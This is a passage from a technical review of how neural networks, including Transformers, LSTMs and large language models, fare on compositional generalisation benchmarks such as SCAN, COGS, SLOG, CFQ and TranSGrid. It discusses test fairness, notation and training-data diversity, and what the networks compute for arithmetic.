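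COGS has 21 cases like these, with 1,000 test sentences each, and a network has to learn all of them from the same 24,155 training examples. Kim and Linzen tested a Transformer, an ordinary LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence both forwards and backwards. On new sentences from the same pool as the training data, all three scored between 96 and 99 per cent. On the 21 cases, they averaged 35, 32 and 16 per cent respectively. The table gives average accuracy on some of the cases, in per cent.

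| What changes between training and test | Transformer | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb ("blessed") becomes passive | 99 | 48 | 45 |
| Object ("cockroach") becomes subject | 87 | 51 | 28 |
| Object that is a name ("Charlie") becomes subject | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Subject ("hedgehog") becomes object | 31 | 18 | 5 |
| Prepositional phrase moves from object to subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
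| More clauses inside one another than in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks did badly on lexical cases but rarely failed completely, and small changes to a case made a large difference. The Transformer was almost twice as accurate at turning an object into a subject when the noun was "cockroach" as when it was "Charlie", though the formula for a name is simpler. Scores on most cases also varied widely between networks that differed only in random seed. All three designs failed almost completely on the structural cases. The only successes were on strings of prepositional phrases one level deeper than any in training, like "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor", and even there the LSTM averaged 2 per cent.

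Extra training examples helped the networks use words in new roles but not handle new structures. When Kim and Linzen gave the networks 100 training examples with "hedgehog" as subject instead of one, accuracy on "hedgehog" as object rose to between 86 and 93 per cent. But accuracy on prepositional phrases attached to subjects stayed at zero, because none of the added sentences contained such phrases. Making the Transformer almost five times larger did not help either.

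Exact-match scoring doesn't show how close some wrong answers were to being correct. Given "A balloon was blessed", an LSTM might produce a formula with the right structure but the wrong verb, saying that somebody inflated the balloon. Kim (2021), in *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, found such substitutions in all the networks she tested. For example, "Emma saw Lina" became a formula in which Emma saw Audrey. She then trained the Transformer on a second task, translating sentences word by word, to make its output follow the input words more closely. Lexical generalisation improved greatly, but structural generalisation remained poor. The two kinds of failure therefore seem to have at least partly different causes.

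People do not face quite the same test, because children hear a few sentences with a prepositional phrase attached to the subject. In a sample of speech addressed to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 such statements, compared with over 100 in which the phrase was attached to the object. Nobody had tested whether people could interpret sentences with the phrase attached to the subject without having encountered any before.

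Only 3 of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so a network that solved every lexical case but no structural ones would score 18/21, or 86 per cent. Fu and Liu (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* that fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights now score 81 to 84 per cent on COGS, which a model could reach without solving any structural case.

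Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, addressed this imbalance with 17 further structural cases. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), they fall into four groups:

- Six cases require deeper nesting than the training data contain.
- Four attach a prepositional phrase or a relative clause to a noun in a new position. An example would be going from "Ann saw the cat that slept" to "The cat that slept saw Ann".
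- One changes which part of a relative clause is missing, as between "the cake that Ann gave to Bill" and "the friend that Ann gave the cake to".
- Six involve questions with words like "who" and "what".

The Transformers that Li and colleagues tested reached at most 40.6 per cent, although some had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The AM-Parser, a specialised system that builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, reached 70.8 per cent. One would expect a much higher score if building in composition were enough, so a compositional system can evidently have gaps of its own, as the critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn argued.

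### Measuring how new a combination is

"Jump" and "hedgehog" are combinations that somebody picked by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a split that did not depend on one person's choice of what to leave out. They generated 239,357 questions about films, companies and family relations, together with queries that find the answers in Freebase, a public database. The network has to translate a question into a query. "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, becomes

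`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

This dataset is called Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It is generated from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. They argue that a good test of compositional generalisation should have nearly the same mix of atoms in training and test but a very different mix of compounds. The network has then been trained on all the parts and has to combine them in new ways.

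To measure how different two mixes are, let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ its share in the test set. Then

divergence = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ^α × *q*ₖ^(1−α)

The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no items in common. The number α determines how much the training shares count. It is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

Suppose the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". If the atoms are the two verbs, the two question patterns and the three names, each atom appears once in each set. Every share is 1/7, so the sum is 7 × 1/7 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. If the compounds are the pairings of verb and question pattern, the training set has "who directed" and "did … produce",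 while the test set has "who produced" and "did … direct". The sets share no compounds, so every product in the sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

The reason for the small α is easier to see when the two sets overlap. Say that compound A makes up 10 per cent of the test and compound B 90 per cent, and that these shares are the other way round in training. The compound divergence is

1 − (0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) ≈ 0.15

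With α at 0.5, the compound divergence would be 0.40. If B falls to 1 per cent of the training set, it is only 0.30, but if B disappears, it rises to 0.87. So the measure depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often. The real calculation also gives less weight to compounds that mostly occur as parts of the same larger ones, to avoid counting them twice.

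Keysers and colleagues then used a program to build the splits. It added examples one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each to bring the two divergences as close as possible to their targets. For CFQ, it reached a compound divergence of about 0.7 with an atom divergence of 0.02. Splitting by query length gave a compound divergence of only 0.18.

An LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, all scored above 97 per cent on a random split of CFQ. On the splits with the highest compound divergence, they scored 14.9, 17.9 and 18.9 per cent respectively, despite about 96,000 training examples. When SCAN was split the same way, scores fell from almost 100 per cent to between 1 and 6 per cent. Many errors on CFQ were omissions. For example, when given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best network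 produced a query that ignored "female".

Between these extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. In CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy between splits, and differences in length for only 11 to 22 per cent. This is strong evidence that new combinations cause difficulty even when the sequences are not much longer. But a correlation across splits of one dataset does not show that compound divergence measures difficulty in general. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that networks generalise better when their training data contain a greater variety of constructions, and they note that this conflicts with the explanation based on compound divergence.

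Kim and Linzen objected that a split chosen by a formula may not correspond to any distinction a linguist would recognise, so a low score does not show which rule the network lacks. Each COGS case isolates one kind of change, and the critical combination never occurs in training. This makes a failure easier to diagnose than in CFQ, which is a broader test.

### The same inference with different nouns

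SCAN, COGS and CFQ all put familiar words into new combinations, whereas *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) puts new words into familiar combinations. People can tell that "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug" without knowing what "blicket" or "wug" means, because "all", "some" and "don't" mean the same whatever nouns and verbs surround them.

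The networks had to classify the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Goodwin and colleagues generated the sentences from a template with a quantifier, a noun and a verb, plus optional modifiers and negation. "All brown dogs that bark don't run" uses every position. The nouns and verbs came in groups of six, and each group formed a chain like "dogs", "mammals" and "animals". The quantifiers and other grammatical words were the same for every group, so the networks saw them with many different nouns and verbs. The smaller training set had 20 groups and about 52,000 sentence pairs, and the larger had 185 groups and about 479,000 pairs.

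Three recurrent network designs and one convolutional design scored between 93 and 96 per cent on new sentences with familiar words. Goodwin and colleagues then replaced all the nouns and verbs with new ones and ran three tests.

The simplest test used pairs with the same noun and verb in both sentences, so that the answer depended only on the grammatical words. On pairs like the one about blickets, in which exactly one of the two sentences must be true, the four networks trained on the smaller set scored 24, 56, 73 and 91 per cent. With the larger training set, scores ranged from 74 to 86 per cent. Accuracy also varied widely between groups of invented words, with a standard deviation of 11 to 20 percentage points for networks trained on the smaller set. The groups differed only in which invented words they contained, so a learner with a fixed meaning for "all" and "some" would have treated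 them alike.

For the second test, Goodwin and colleagues took pairs that a network had classified correctly and swapped the two sentences. "All blickets wug" implies "All red blickets wug" whichever sentence comes first, so only the label for the direction has to change. For pairs in which exactly one sentence must be true, the label stays the same. Yet the networks trained on the smaller set got only 57 to 67 per cent of these pairs right after the swap, and those trained on the larger set got 66 to 84 per cent right.

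The third test changed one grammatical word, such as "all" to "some", in a correctly classified pair of sentences. Results again depended on details that should not matter. One network was always correct when the change removed a certain modifier from the first sentence, but averaged 87 per cent when it removed the modifier from the second.

The first test is the most convincing of the three because it uses the same noun and verb in both sentences, which leaves nothing to guess. The other two tests started from the networks' correct answers, and some of those may have been lucky guesses, since the new words entered as random lists of numbers that gave the networks no information about them. Like BERT, the networks had learned something that carries over to new words, since many of their scores were far above chance, but how well it carried over depended on the words.

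### What the first tests measured and what they left out

The table lists what each test keeps out of training and how networks first scored. For SCAN and SLOG, it gives the best network's score. Each network learned only from that test's training set, except for some of those tested on SLOG.

| Test | Kept out of training | Original score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | A random fifth of the commands | 99.8 |
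| SCAN, "turn left" | All longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| SCAN, length | Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| SCAN, "jump" | All longer commands with "jump" | 1.2 |
| COGS | 21 kinds of new combination, 18 of them lexical | 16–35 |
| SLOG | 17 kinds of new structure | 40.6 |
| CFQ | Combinations of rules, chosen for high compound divergence | 15–19 |
| Invented words in contradictory pairs (smaller training set) | All nouns and verbs in the test | 24–91 |

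In each of these tests, the input contains everything the output must express. "Jump twice and run" specifies the actions and their order, and running is the same whether or not a jump came before it. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that tasks such as SCAN and COGS therefore do not test two important abilities: learning how actions interact, and working out which actions would achieve a goal.

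Their own test, TranSGrid, requires both. The network receives two boards of 6 × 6 digits and must produce a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move can shift a row or column, swap it with its neighbour, or rotate a block of four digits. Any series that works counts as correct. The effect of a move depends on the moves before it, because shifting a row can change which digits a later rotation moves. Qi and colleagues built many of the test problems around twelve sequences of three to five moves that largely cancel out, leaving only a few digits in new places.

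The largest of seven Transformers trained on 30 million problems that took one to nine moves to create solved 79.6 per cent of an ordinary test set but only 55.3 per cent of TranSGrid. It solved 15.8 per cent of TranSGrid's hardest third, where the problems took nine to twelve moves to create. Length did not fully explain the gap, which remained on problems no longer than those in training.

Qi and colleagues then removed each difficulty in turn. When they changed the problems of up to nine moves so that the moves affected separate parts of the board, the largest model solved 78.4 per cent, about as many as on the ordinary test. When they instead supplied every move except the last, it solved 65.3 per cent at the first attempt, and 78.4 per cent if any correct answer among eight candidates counted. They conclude that either simplification is enough to turn TranSGrid into an ordinary test.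 The evidence is good for interaction between moves but weaker for working back from a goal, because the model's first-attempt score stayed well below its score on the ordinary test, and because it had only one move left to produce.

TranSGrid also tests more than Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, because it requires a network to plan a series of moves. A network might fail at this planning and still interpret "jump twice" correctly the first time the phrase appeared.

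## How much of the failure comes from the test and the training data?

A network may score zero on a test because it cannot learn the rule, because training stopped too soon, because its answers used the wrong notation, or because its training examples fit more than one rule. To separate these causes, researchers have rerun SCAN and COGS with changes to details such as training time and notation. Some scores rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while others barely changed. Tests can also overstate a network's ability if they include combinations that only look new.

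### Stopping too early

Kim and Linzen, whose Transformer averaged 35 per cent on the 21 cases in COGS, used a standard method to decide when to stop training. They regularly checked the network on new sentences from the same pool as the training data, and stopped once several checks in a row showed no improvement. On COGS this can stop training too early, because networks soon get nearly all of those sentences right, and the checks then show no progress even if the network is still getting better at the new combinations.

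Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, switched off this stopping rule in Kim and Linzen's own code, and accuracy rose to 65 per cent. Adjusting a few other training settings raised it to 81 per cent. The results also varied much less. In the original setup, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 had reduced accuracy to 2.5 per cent.

One of those settings concerns how a Transformer keeps track of word order. It adds a position vector to each word's vector, and engineers have to choose the relative size of the two. Csordás and colleagues compared three common choices. The networks scored 62, 78 and 80 per cent on the new combinations, but all scored 100 per cent on ordinary test sentences, so the ordinary test could not show which choice was best. Encoding the distance between words instead of their absolute positions added only about a point on COGS, although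 it made a large difference on longer sequences in SCAN.

COGS has no separate set of new combinations for choosing such settings, so Csordás and colleagues had to use the test cases to choose them, which may make the 81 per cent slightly too high. The improvement was also limited to cases with words in new roles. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, list the improved Transformer's accuracy as 95 per cent on the 18 lexical cases and zero on the three structural ones, which averages to about 81 per cent across all 21.

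Better training settings barely helped on CFQ either, raising average accuracy on the splits with the highest compound divergence from 19 to 20 per cent. They helped more on a test that involves reversing, copying and otherwise rearranging lists. Accuracy on new combinations of these operations rose from 72 to 87 per cent with longer training, and to 96 per cent with a different version of the Transformer. Poor training therefore explains much of the early failure on some tests and almost none of it on others.

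### How the notation affects the score

COGS tests whether a network understands a sentence by having it write a formula, which gets no credit unless every symbol matches the expected answer. Wu and colleagues suspected that networks were failing partly because of the notation, so they changed it without changing the meaning.

The original data splits a variable such as x1 into three symbols ("x", an underscore and a number) but represents a name such as "Emma" as a single symbol. In the training formulas, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. A network trained on these formulas is likely to write "x" after a comma even where a name belongs. When Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore, leaving only the number, the Transformer's accuracy rose from 62 to 81 per cent on names that it had seen only in isolation and now had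 to use as objects. The same tendency could explain why Kim and Linzen's Transformer did worse on "Charlie" than on "cockroach". The LSTM's results were less consistent, and it lost some of its gains when Wu and colleagues also removed the commas.

The notation also made deeply nested sentences harder. Variables are numbered by word position, so a sentence longer than any in training needs numbers that the network has never used. If the highest number in training is 47, the network's vector for 48 is still random at test time. Wu and colleagues joined training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which added long sequences but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose far above any published result, so most of the failure on these two structural cases came from length.

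The third structural case, with sentences such as "The cake on the table burned", was harder to fix. In training, prepositional phrases are always attached to objects, which come late in the sentence, so the variables in those phrases have fairly high numbers. To interpret the test sentence, the network has to attach "on the table" to x1. Wu and colleagues found that the networks instead always produced a number that had occurred in that place in training.

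They tried to break this link by moving some objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", and by inserting "um" at random points. The Transformer's accuracy rose from zero to 20.5 per cent and the LSTM's to 8.7 per cent. In another version, they added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". This raised the Transformer's score to 24.7 per cent and the LSTM's to 54.9 per cent. When the formula also used the same symbol for these phrases as for prepositional phrases, the scores were 82.7 and 88.7 per cent.

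Moisio and colleagues doubted that word position explained the last two results. If it did, adding the "painting" phrases only to subjects should work as well as adding them in both positions, because the missing numbers occur in subjects. In their repeat of the experiment with a Transformer, the score was 32.0 per cent with the phrases in both positions but only 0.2 per cent with the phrases in subjects alone. With the shared symbol, the scores were 83.8 and 81.8 per cent respectively. Sharing the symbol in effect makes "painting" another preposition, so the training data includes prepositional phrases attached to subjects, and the network only has to learn that "on" behaves like "painting". The notation therefore explains part of the failure on this case, but probably less than Wu and colleagues thought.

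The original notation also helped the networks by linking each variable's number to a word's position. Wu and colleagues' revised test, ReCOGS, removes that link by numbering variables at random, and it accepts any consistent renumbering in the answer. Networks scored lower on ReCOGS than on a version that kept the link, evidently because they had been using it to work out which variable was which. On the ReCOGS version of "The cake on the table burned", the LSTM averaged 13.4 per cent and the Transformer 4.5 per cent.

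Changing the notation can also remove something the test is supposed to measure. An earlier revision of COGS removed variables, and networks scored much higher on it. But it translated "A zebra needs to walk" into a formula that means "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", where the second zebra could be a different animal. Wu and colleagues argue that part of the improvement was therefore illusory.

### Did the examples determine the answer?

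Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that a test may demand an answer that its training data do not support. In their example, English allows "the sleepy cat" but not "the asleep cat". Someone who had met both adjectives only after "is", as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the cat is asleep", could not tell from those examples which of them can go before a noun. COGS may also demand such an answer. If prepositional phrases follow only objects in training, a learner could reasonably conclude that they cannot follow subjects.

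Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) precisely defined a fair test in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They treat each answer as the result of several operations applied one after another along a tree. A training set is fair if it includes every combination of inputs that each operation can receive. A simple learner that memorised each operation's results in a separate table could then answer every test question.

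Their smallest example has eight logical formulas. T and F stand for true and false, ¬ means "not", and ε is an operation that changes nothing. A ⇒ B is false only when A is true and B is false.

| In training | In the test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ εF |

In the training formulas, ¬ and ε each occur with both T and F. The right-hand sides work out to F, T, F and T, so ⇒ also occurs with all four possible pairs of values. A learner that has never seen T ⇒ ¬T can look up ¬T, which is F, and then look up T ⇒ F, which is also F. This works only if training gives the value of each right-hand side as well as the final answer, because otherwise the learner cannot tell what to record for each operation.

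Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger fair test. The task was to tell whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One pair was "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". Training also included pairs of phrases from inside the sentences, which supplied the intermediate answers. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Four standard designs, including LSTMs with and without attention, scored between 47 and 54 per cent. Two designs made for the task, which matched the sentences part by part and combined the parts along a given tree, scored 80 and 90 per cent.

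Standard networks can therefore fail even when the training data determine every answer. The LSTM without attention got 98 per cent of its training examples right but only 53 per cent of its test examples. Networks twice as wide made the same errors. The study did not include a Transformer.

Jabbar and colleagues apply a stronger version of the argument to COGS. They compare the subject-phrase case with an easy lexical one, in which a name such as "Paula" appears in training only by itself. Other names appear as both subjects and objects, so a network only has to recognise that "Paula" is a name. In two experiments on ReCOGS, they took away the evidence it needs:

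- They gave "Paula" a formula like that of a verb. Accuracy on "Paula" as subject fell from 92 to 3 per cent.
- They restored the normal formula but removed every sentence with a name as its subject. Accuracy on "Paula" as subject was then 22 per cent.

The second experiment makes an easy lexical case much more like the hard structural one. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the two cases differ in kind, and that the structural case is not a well-posed question for a network trained only on this data. They also tested T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, which would have included many subjects with prepositional phrases. T5 scored 76 per cent on the subject-phrase case in ReCOGS. But it had scored zero on the same case in earlier tests on the original COGS, so experience of English was probably not enough without a better notation.

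Two studies help show what evidence the training data lacks. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) tested a system that combines phrases with the operations of a formal grammar. It scored 100 per cent on all 18 lexical cases in COGS and zero on the subject-phrase case, which requires an operation that never occurs in the training data. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) calculated, without training a model, what a learner would have to treat as equivalent for the training data to cover each test sentence. When a word moved from one role to another, treating the roles as interchangeable covered at least 99.8 per cent of the sentences. Words seen only by themselves also had to be grouped with other words of the same class. Even the lexical cases therefore require assumptions that go beyond the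 examples.

Moisio and colleagues reply that this standard of fairness is too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe their condition as a minimal requirement for a fair test, but as defined it is only sufficient, so training sets that don't meet it might also be fair. People understand sentences with subjects of a form they have never met, such as a long clause about a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and went to sleep in its burrow. Moisio and colleagues also argue that Jabbar and colleagues' experiments show only that the structural case is harder.

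The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a reader of that sentence has years of experience with many kinds of subjects and objects. Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky studied a version of the task with adults learning an artificial language, but those adults already knew at least one language. A better test of whether the requirement is too strict is to give a network more evidence about noun phrases in general while still never showing it a subject with a prepositional phrase.

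### More kinds of words and phrases

In SCAN, "walk", "run" and "look" are the only verbs besides "jump" that have an action of their own, so a network has just three examples from which to learn that any such verb can go before "twice". In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added more verbs to the training data and used them freely in longer commands, but still showed "jump" only by itself. Transformers then got close to 100 per cent on the "jump" split, according to Moisio and colleagues. In a similar test based on COGS, accuracy fell when Patel and colleagues reduced the number of example words.

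Lake and Baroni had improved their network's score by adding longer commands with "jump" to the training data, which revealed part of the answer. Patel and colleagues instead added new verbs. These provided no information about "jump" itself, but they did provide more evidence for treating verbs as a group, which the network seems to have lacked.

Moisio and colleagues extended this idea from words to phrases. They define the type diversity of a category as the number of ways to build a member of it. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are both built from an article and a noun, while "a cat on a mat" is built differently. By this count COGS is very uneven, with about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases such as "a cat", and phrases with a preposition. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, had attributed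 the difficulty of structural cases to a weakness of the networks, but Moisio and colleagues suspected that the imbalance in the data was responsible.

They added new kinds of noun phrase to the training data in stages and tested Transformers on subjects with prepositional phrases. No such subjects appeared in training. Each row of the table also includes the additions in the rows above it. The last column shows the standard deviation across 12 random seeds, in percentage points.

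| Added to the training data | Accuracy (per cent) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone" after subjects | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| The same phrases after objects | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| Plural nouns | 69.3 | 12.7 |
| New verb tenses | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 | 1.9 |

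The amount of data does not explain the improvement. The first row already includes 60 per cent more examples than the original training set, made by swapping words in existing sentences, and these extra examples had no effect. The new verb tenses made the data more varied without adding a new kind of noun phrase, and they raised accuracy by only four points, well within the variation between seeds.

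This is the best evidence on the dispute about fairness. Even in the last row, the training data contain no subject with a prepositional phrase, so the test is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' definition, yet the Transformers got more than nine out of ten sentences right. A network can therefore learn where a structure may appear from where similar structures appear. The first row supports Jabbar and colleagues on the narrower point that the original data contained very little evidence for such subjects.

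Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN to compare words and structures under equal conditions. They held out one verb ("jump"), one verb phrase pattern ("opposite", as in "walk opposite right") and one pattern for arranging three phrases. Each held-out item appeared in training only in its simplest use. They then varied how many other verbs and patterns of each kind were in the training data. Accuracy was between 0 and 3 per cent in all three cases when there was little variety. It reached between 60 and 90 per cent when there was much more, and the two structural cases were no harder than the lexical one.

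However, the comparison may understate how difficult structure is. Each pattern in these versions of SCAN has its own marker word, such as "opposite", so learning a new pattern is similar to learning a new word. In COGS, three prepositions introduce the same structure, so no single word marks it.

The wrong kind of variety can also lower accuracy. Accuracy on "jump" was 93 per cent with 90 extra verbs, but fell to 76 per cent when the training data also included 90 extra verb phrase patterns. The training sets were all about the same size, so more patterns meant fewer examples of each.

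Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, but in Moisio and colleagues' versions of SCAN the two rose together. Adding training verbs that never appear in the test increases the divergence, because it makes the training and test sets less alike, but it also helps the network learn how verbs behave. A high divergence can therefore mean either a harder test or more helpful training data.

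More varied training data and a revised notation raised average accuracy on SLOG, which covers a wider range of structures, from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent. Moisio and colleagues left out four of the 17 cases, three of them because they require variable names that never occur in training. Accuracy on the remaining cases improved unevenly, rising from near zero to about 80 per cent on clauses nested in the middle of others but only from 0 to 1.8 per cent on subjects with relative clauses.

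Moisio and colleagues say their results do not show that enough variety would make a Transformer perfect, or as good as a person. Accuracy usually levelled off below 100 per cent. They tested only Transformers, with one set of training settings per experiment, and many scores depended heavily on the random seed.

Large language models learn from far more varied text than any of these networks, but they are also much larger, so it is hard to say which difference matters more. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) argues that scaling up can be enough for compositional generalisation. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies in which success requires training data that cover the components widely enough. Extra size may not make up for poor coverage. *Representational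 Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) found that adding layers to small Transformers made little difference on a task like SCAN, but the coverage of the training data did matter, with threshold effects.

### Tests that are too easy

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) had made the opposite criticism of SCAN soon after it appeared. In *Jump to better conclusions*, they argued that simple networks could score well without any interesting use of composition, because each action in the output depends heavily on the command but hardly at all on the other actions. When they reversed the task to produce the command from the actions, networks that generalised to some extent on SCAN still struggled.

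Pruthi and colleagues identify a more general way a test can be too easy. They trained small Transformers to apply a series of functions to a string of letters, then tested them on new series of those functions. Three of the functions were "sort", which puts the letters in alphabetical order, "filter", which keeps only the vowels, and "mode", which returns the most frequent letter and settles ties alphabetically. The table shows what three series do to two strings.

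| Order of the functions | "banana" | "tattle" |
|---|---|---|
| mode, filter, sort | a | (nothing) |
| sort, mode, filter | a | (nothing) |
| filter, sort, mode | a | a |

The first two series both return the most frequent letter if it is a vowel and nothing otherwise. A network trained on the first series could learn this as a single function, without representing the three steps, and still get the second series right. It would then appear to have combined familiar steps in a new order. The third series returns the most frequent vowel, so the result differs when a string contains vowels but its most frequent letter is a consonant. The network would get only those strings wrong.

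Pruthi and colleagues call two series of functions composition-equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a chosen set. To measure how much equivalence matters, they divided series of six functions into training and test sets in two ways. Networks trained only on final answers got about 70 per cent of the test right when every test series had an equivalent in the training set, and 4 per cent or less when none did.

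Even partial overlap between the training and test sets made a large difference to accuracy. For this comparison, Pruthi and colleagues had counted two series as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of the strings. When they raised the threshold to 95 per cent, many similar series no longer counted as equivalent and could appear in both sets. Accuracy on the supposedly new series was then 84 per cent.

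A second set of functions largely avoided such overlap. Each function replaced every letter with another according to a random one-to-one table, so different series almost never had the same effect. Networks trained only on final answers scored zero on new series, even those with just two steps, while networks that had also learned to write out the result of each step were nearly perfect. Larger Transformers showed similar trends.

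This difference fits Geiger and colleagues' account of fairness. Their definition would class the harder test as unfair, because training on final answers alone does not show the network what each function does to each intermediate string. The failure may therefore reflect the training data as much as the limits of what the network can learn. It still undermines earlier successes if those came from tests full of equivalent series.

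Writing out the steps did not solve everything. Accuracy also depended on what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage, meaning how well the training data show each function in the positions and next to the neighbours it has in the test. For position, let *p*ⱼ(*f*) be the share of training series with function *f* in position *j*, and *q*ⱼ(*f*) the share of test series. For each position, the difference is

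Σ *q*ⱼ(*f*) × log(*q*ⱼ(*f*) / *p*ⱼ(*f*)), summed over all functions *f*

The overall measure is the average of this difference over the positions, and it is zero when the training and test shares are the same. Suppose there are only two functions, "sort" and "filter". If 90 per cent of training series begin with "sort" but only 10 per cent of test series do, the difference for the first position is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms.

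Accuracy fell steadily as this number rose, whether or not the networks wrote out their steps. It fell faster with equivalent series, probably because they made the networks more likely to learn shortcuts that stopped working when the positions changed. The "jump" split in SCAN is an extreme case of poor coverage, because "jump" never appears next to any other word in training.

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect in a practical task. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems that includes several programs for the same purpose. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set contained other programs that did the same job as those in the test, but hardly improved when it did not. This remained true when function names were replaced with random strings, so the model was not simply linking names to answers.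 But programs with the same purpose may resemble each other in other ways, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence accounts for the whole effect.

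## What do networks compute when they have not learned the rule?

A network's score on a series of functions such as "mode, filter, sort" may not show whether it represented the separate steps. To find out, researchers compare the network's answers with the calculations in its training data, or change part of its internal activity and see how this affects the answer. They usually find something between a table of memorised answers and a general rule.

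### Multiplication from familiar fragments

The few rules of long multiplication work for numbers of any size. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not prevent this drop.

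To see what the model might be reusing, Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph of steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry, then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, and then joining 34 to 3 to make 343. A fragment is one intermediate result together with everything used to compute it. The fragment that ends in 34 also occurs in 7 × 149, so a model trained on one problem could reuse it in the other. The researchers counted how often the fragments in the model's working had occurred in training. Fragments from problems it got right had occurred significantly more often than those from problems it got wrong.

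Two simple patterns that the models learned explain some of their partly correct answers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digits of the numbers are a good guide to the first digit of the product. The models also did not always derive their answers from their written steps. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training data, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

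Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models matched fragments instead of following the procedure. Their evidence is only a correlation, because they had no access to the models' internal activity. Common fragments may also belong to easier problems. For example, a problem full of zeros and ones involves little carrying, and its fragments recur in many other problems.

A model could also have learned every step and still fail on large problems. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2 per cent, that is 67 per cent for 20 steps and 36 per cent for 50. Dziri and colleagues prove a similar result for procedures in which a later mistake can cancel an earlier one. In the models' working, wrong results came more often from correct calculations on wrong inputs than from new mistakes, which fits this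 account. But accumulating errors would not explain why familiar fragments were associated with correct answers.

### Arithmetic from many narrow patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with public weights, so they could test causes directly. They focused on Llama3-8B and gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =". They limited both numbers and the answer to at most 1,000 because the model represents each number in that range as a single token.

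The researchers used activation patching. While the model worked on "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components with a large effect accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it could solve. A few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copied information about the numbers and the operation to the last position. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately between the attention steps, then produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to do this.

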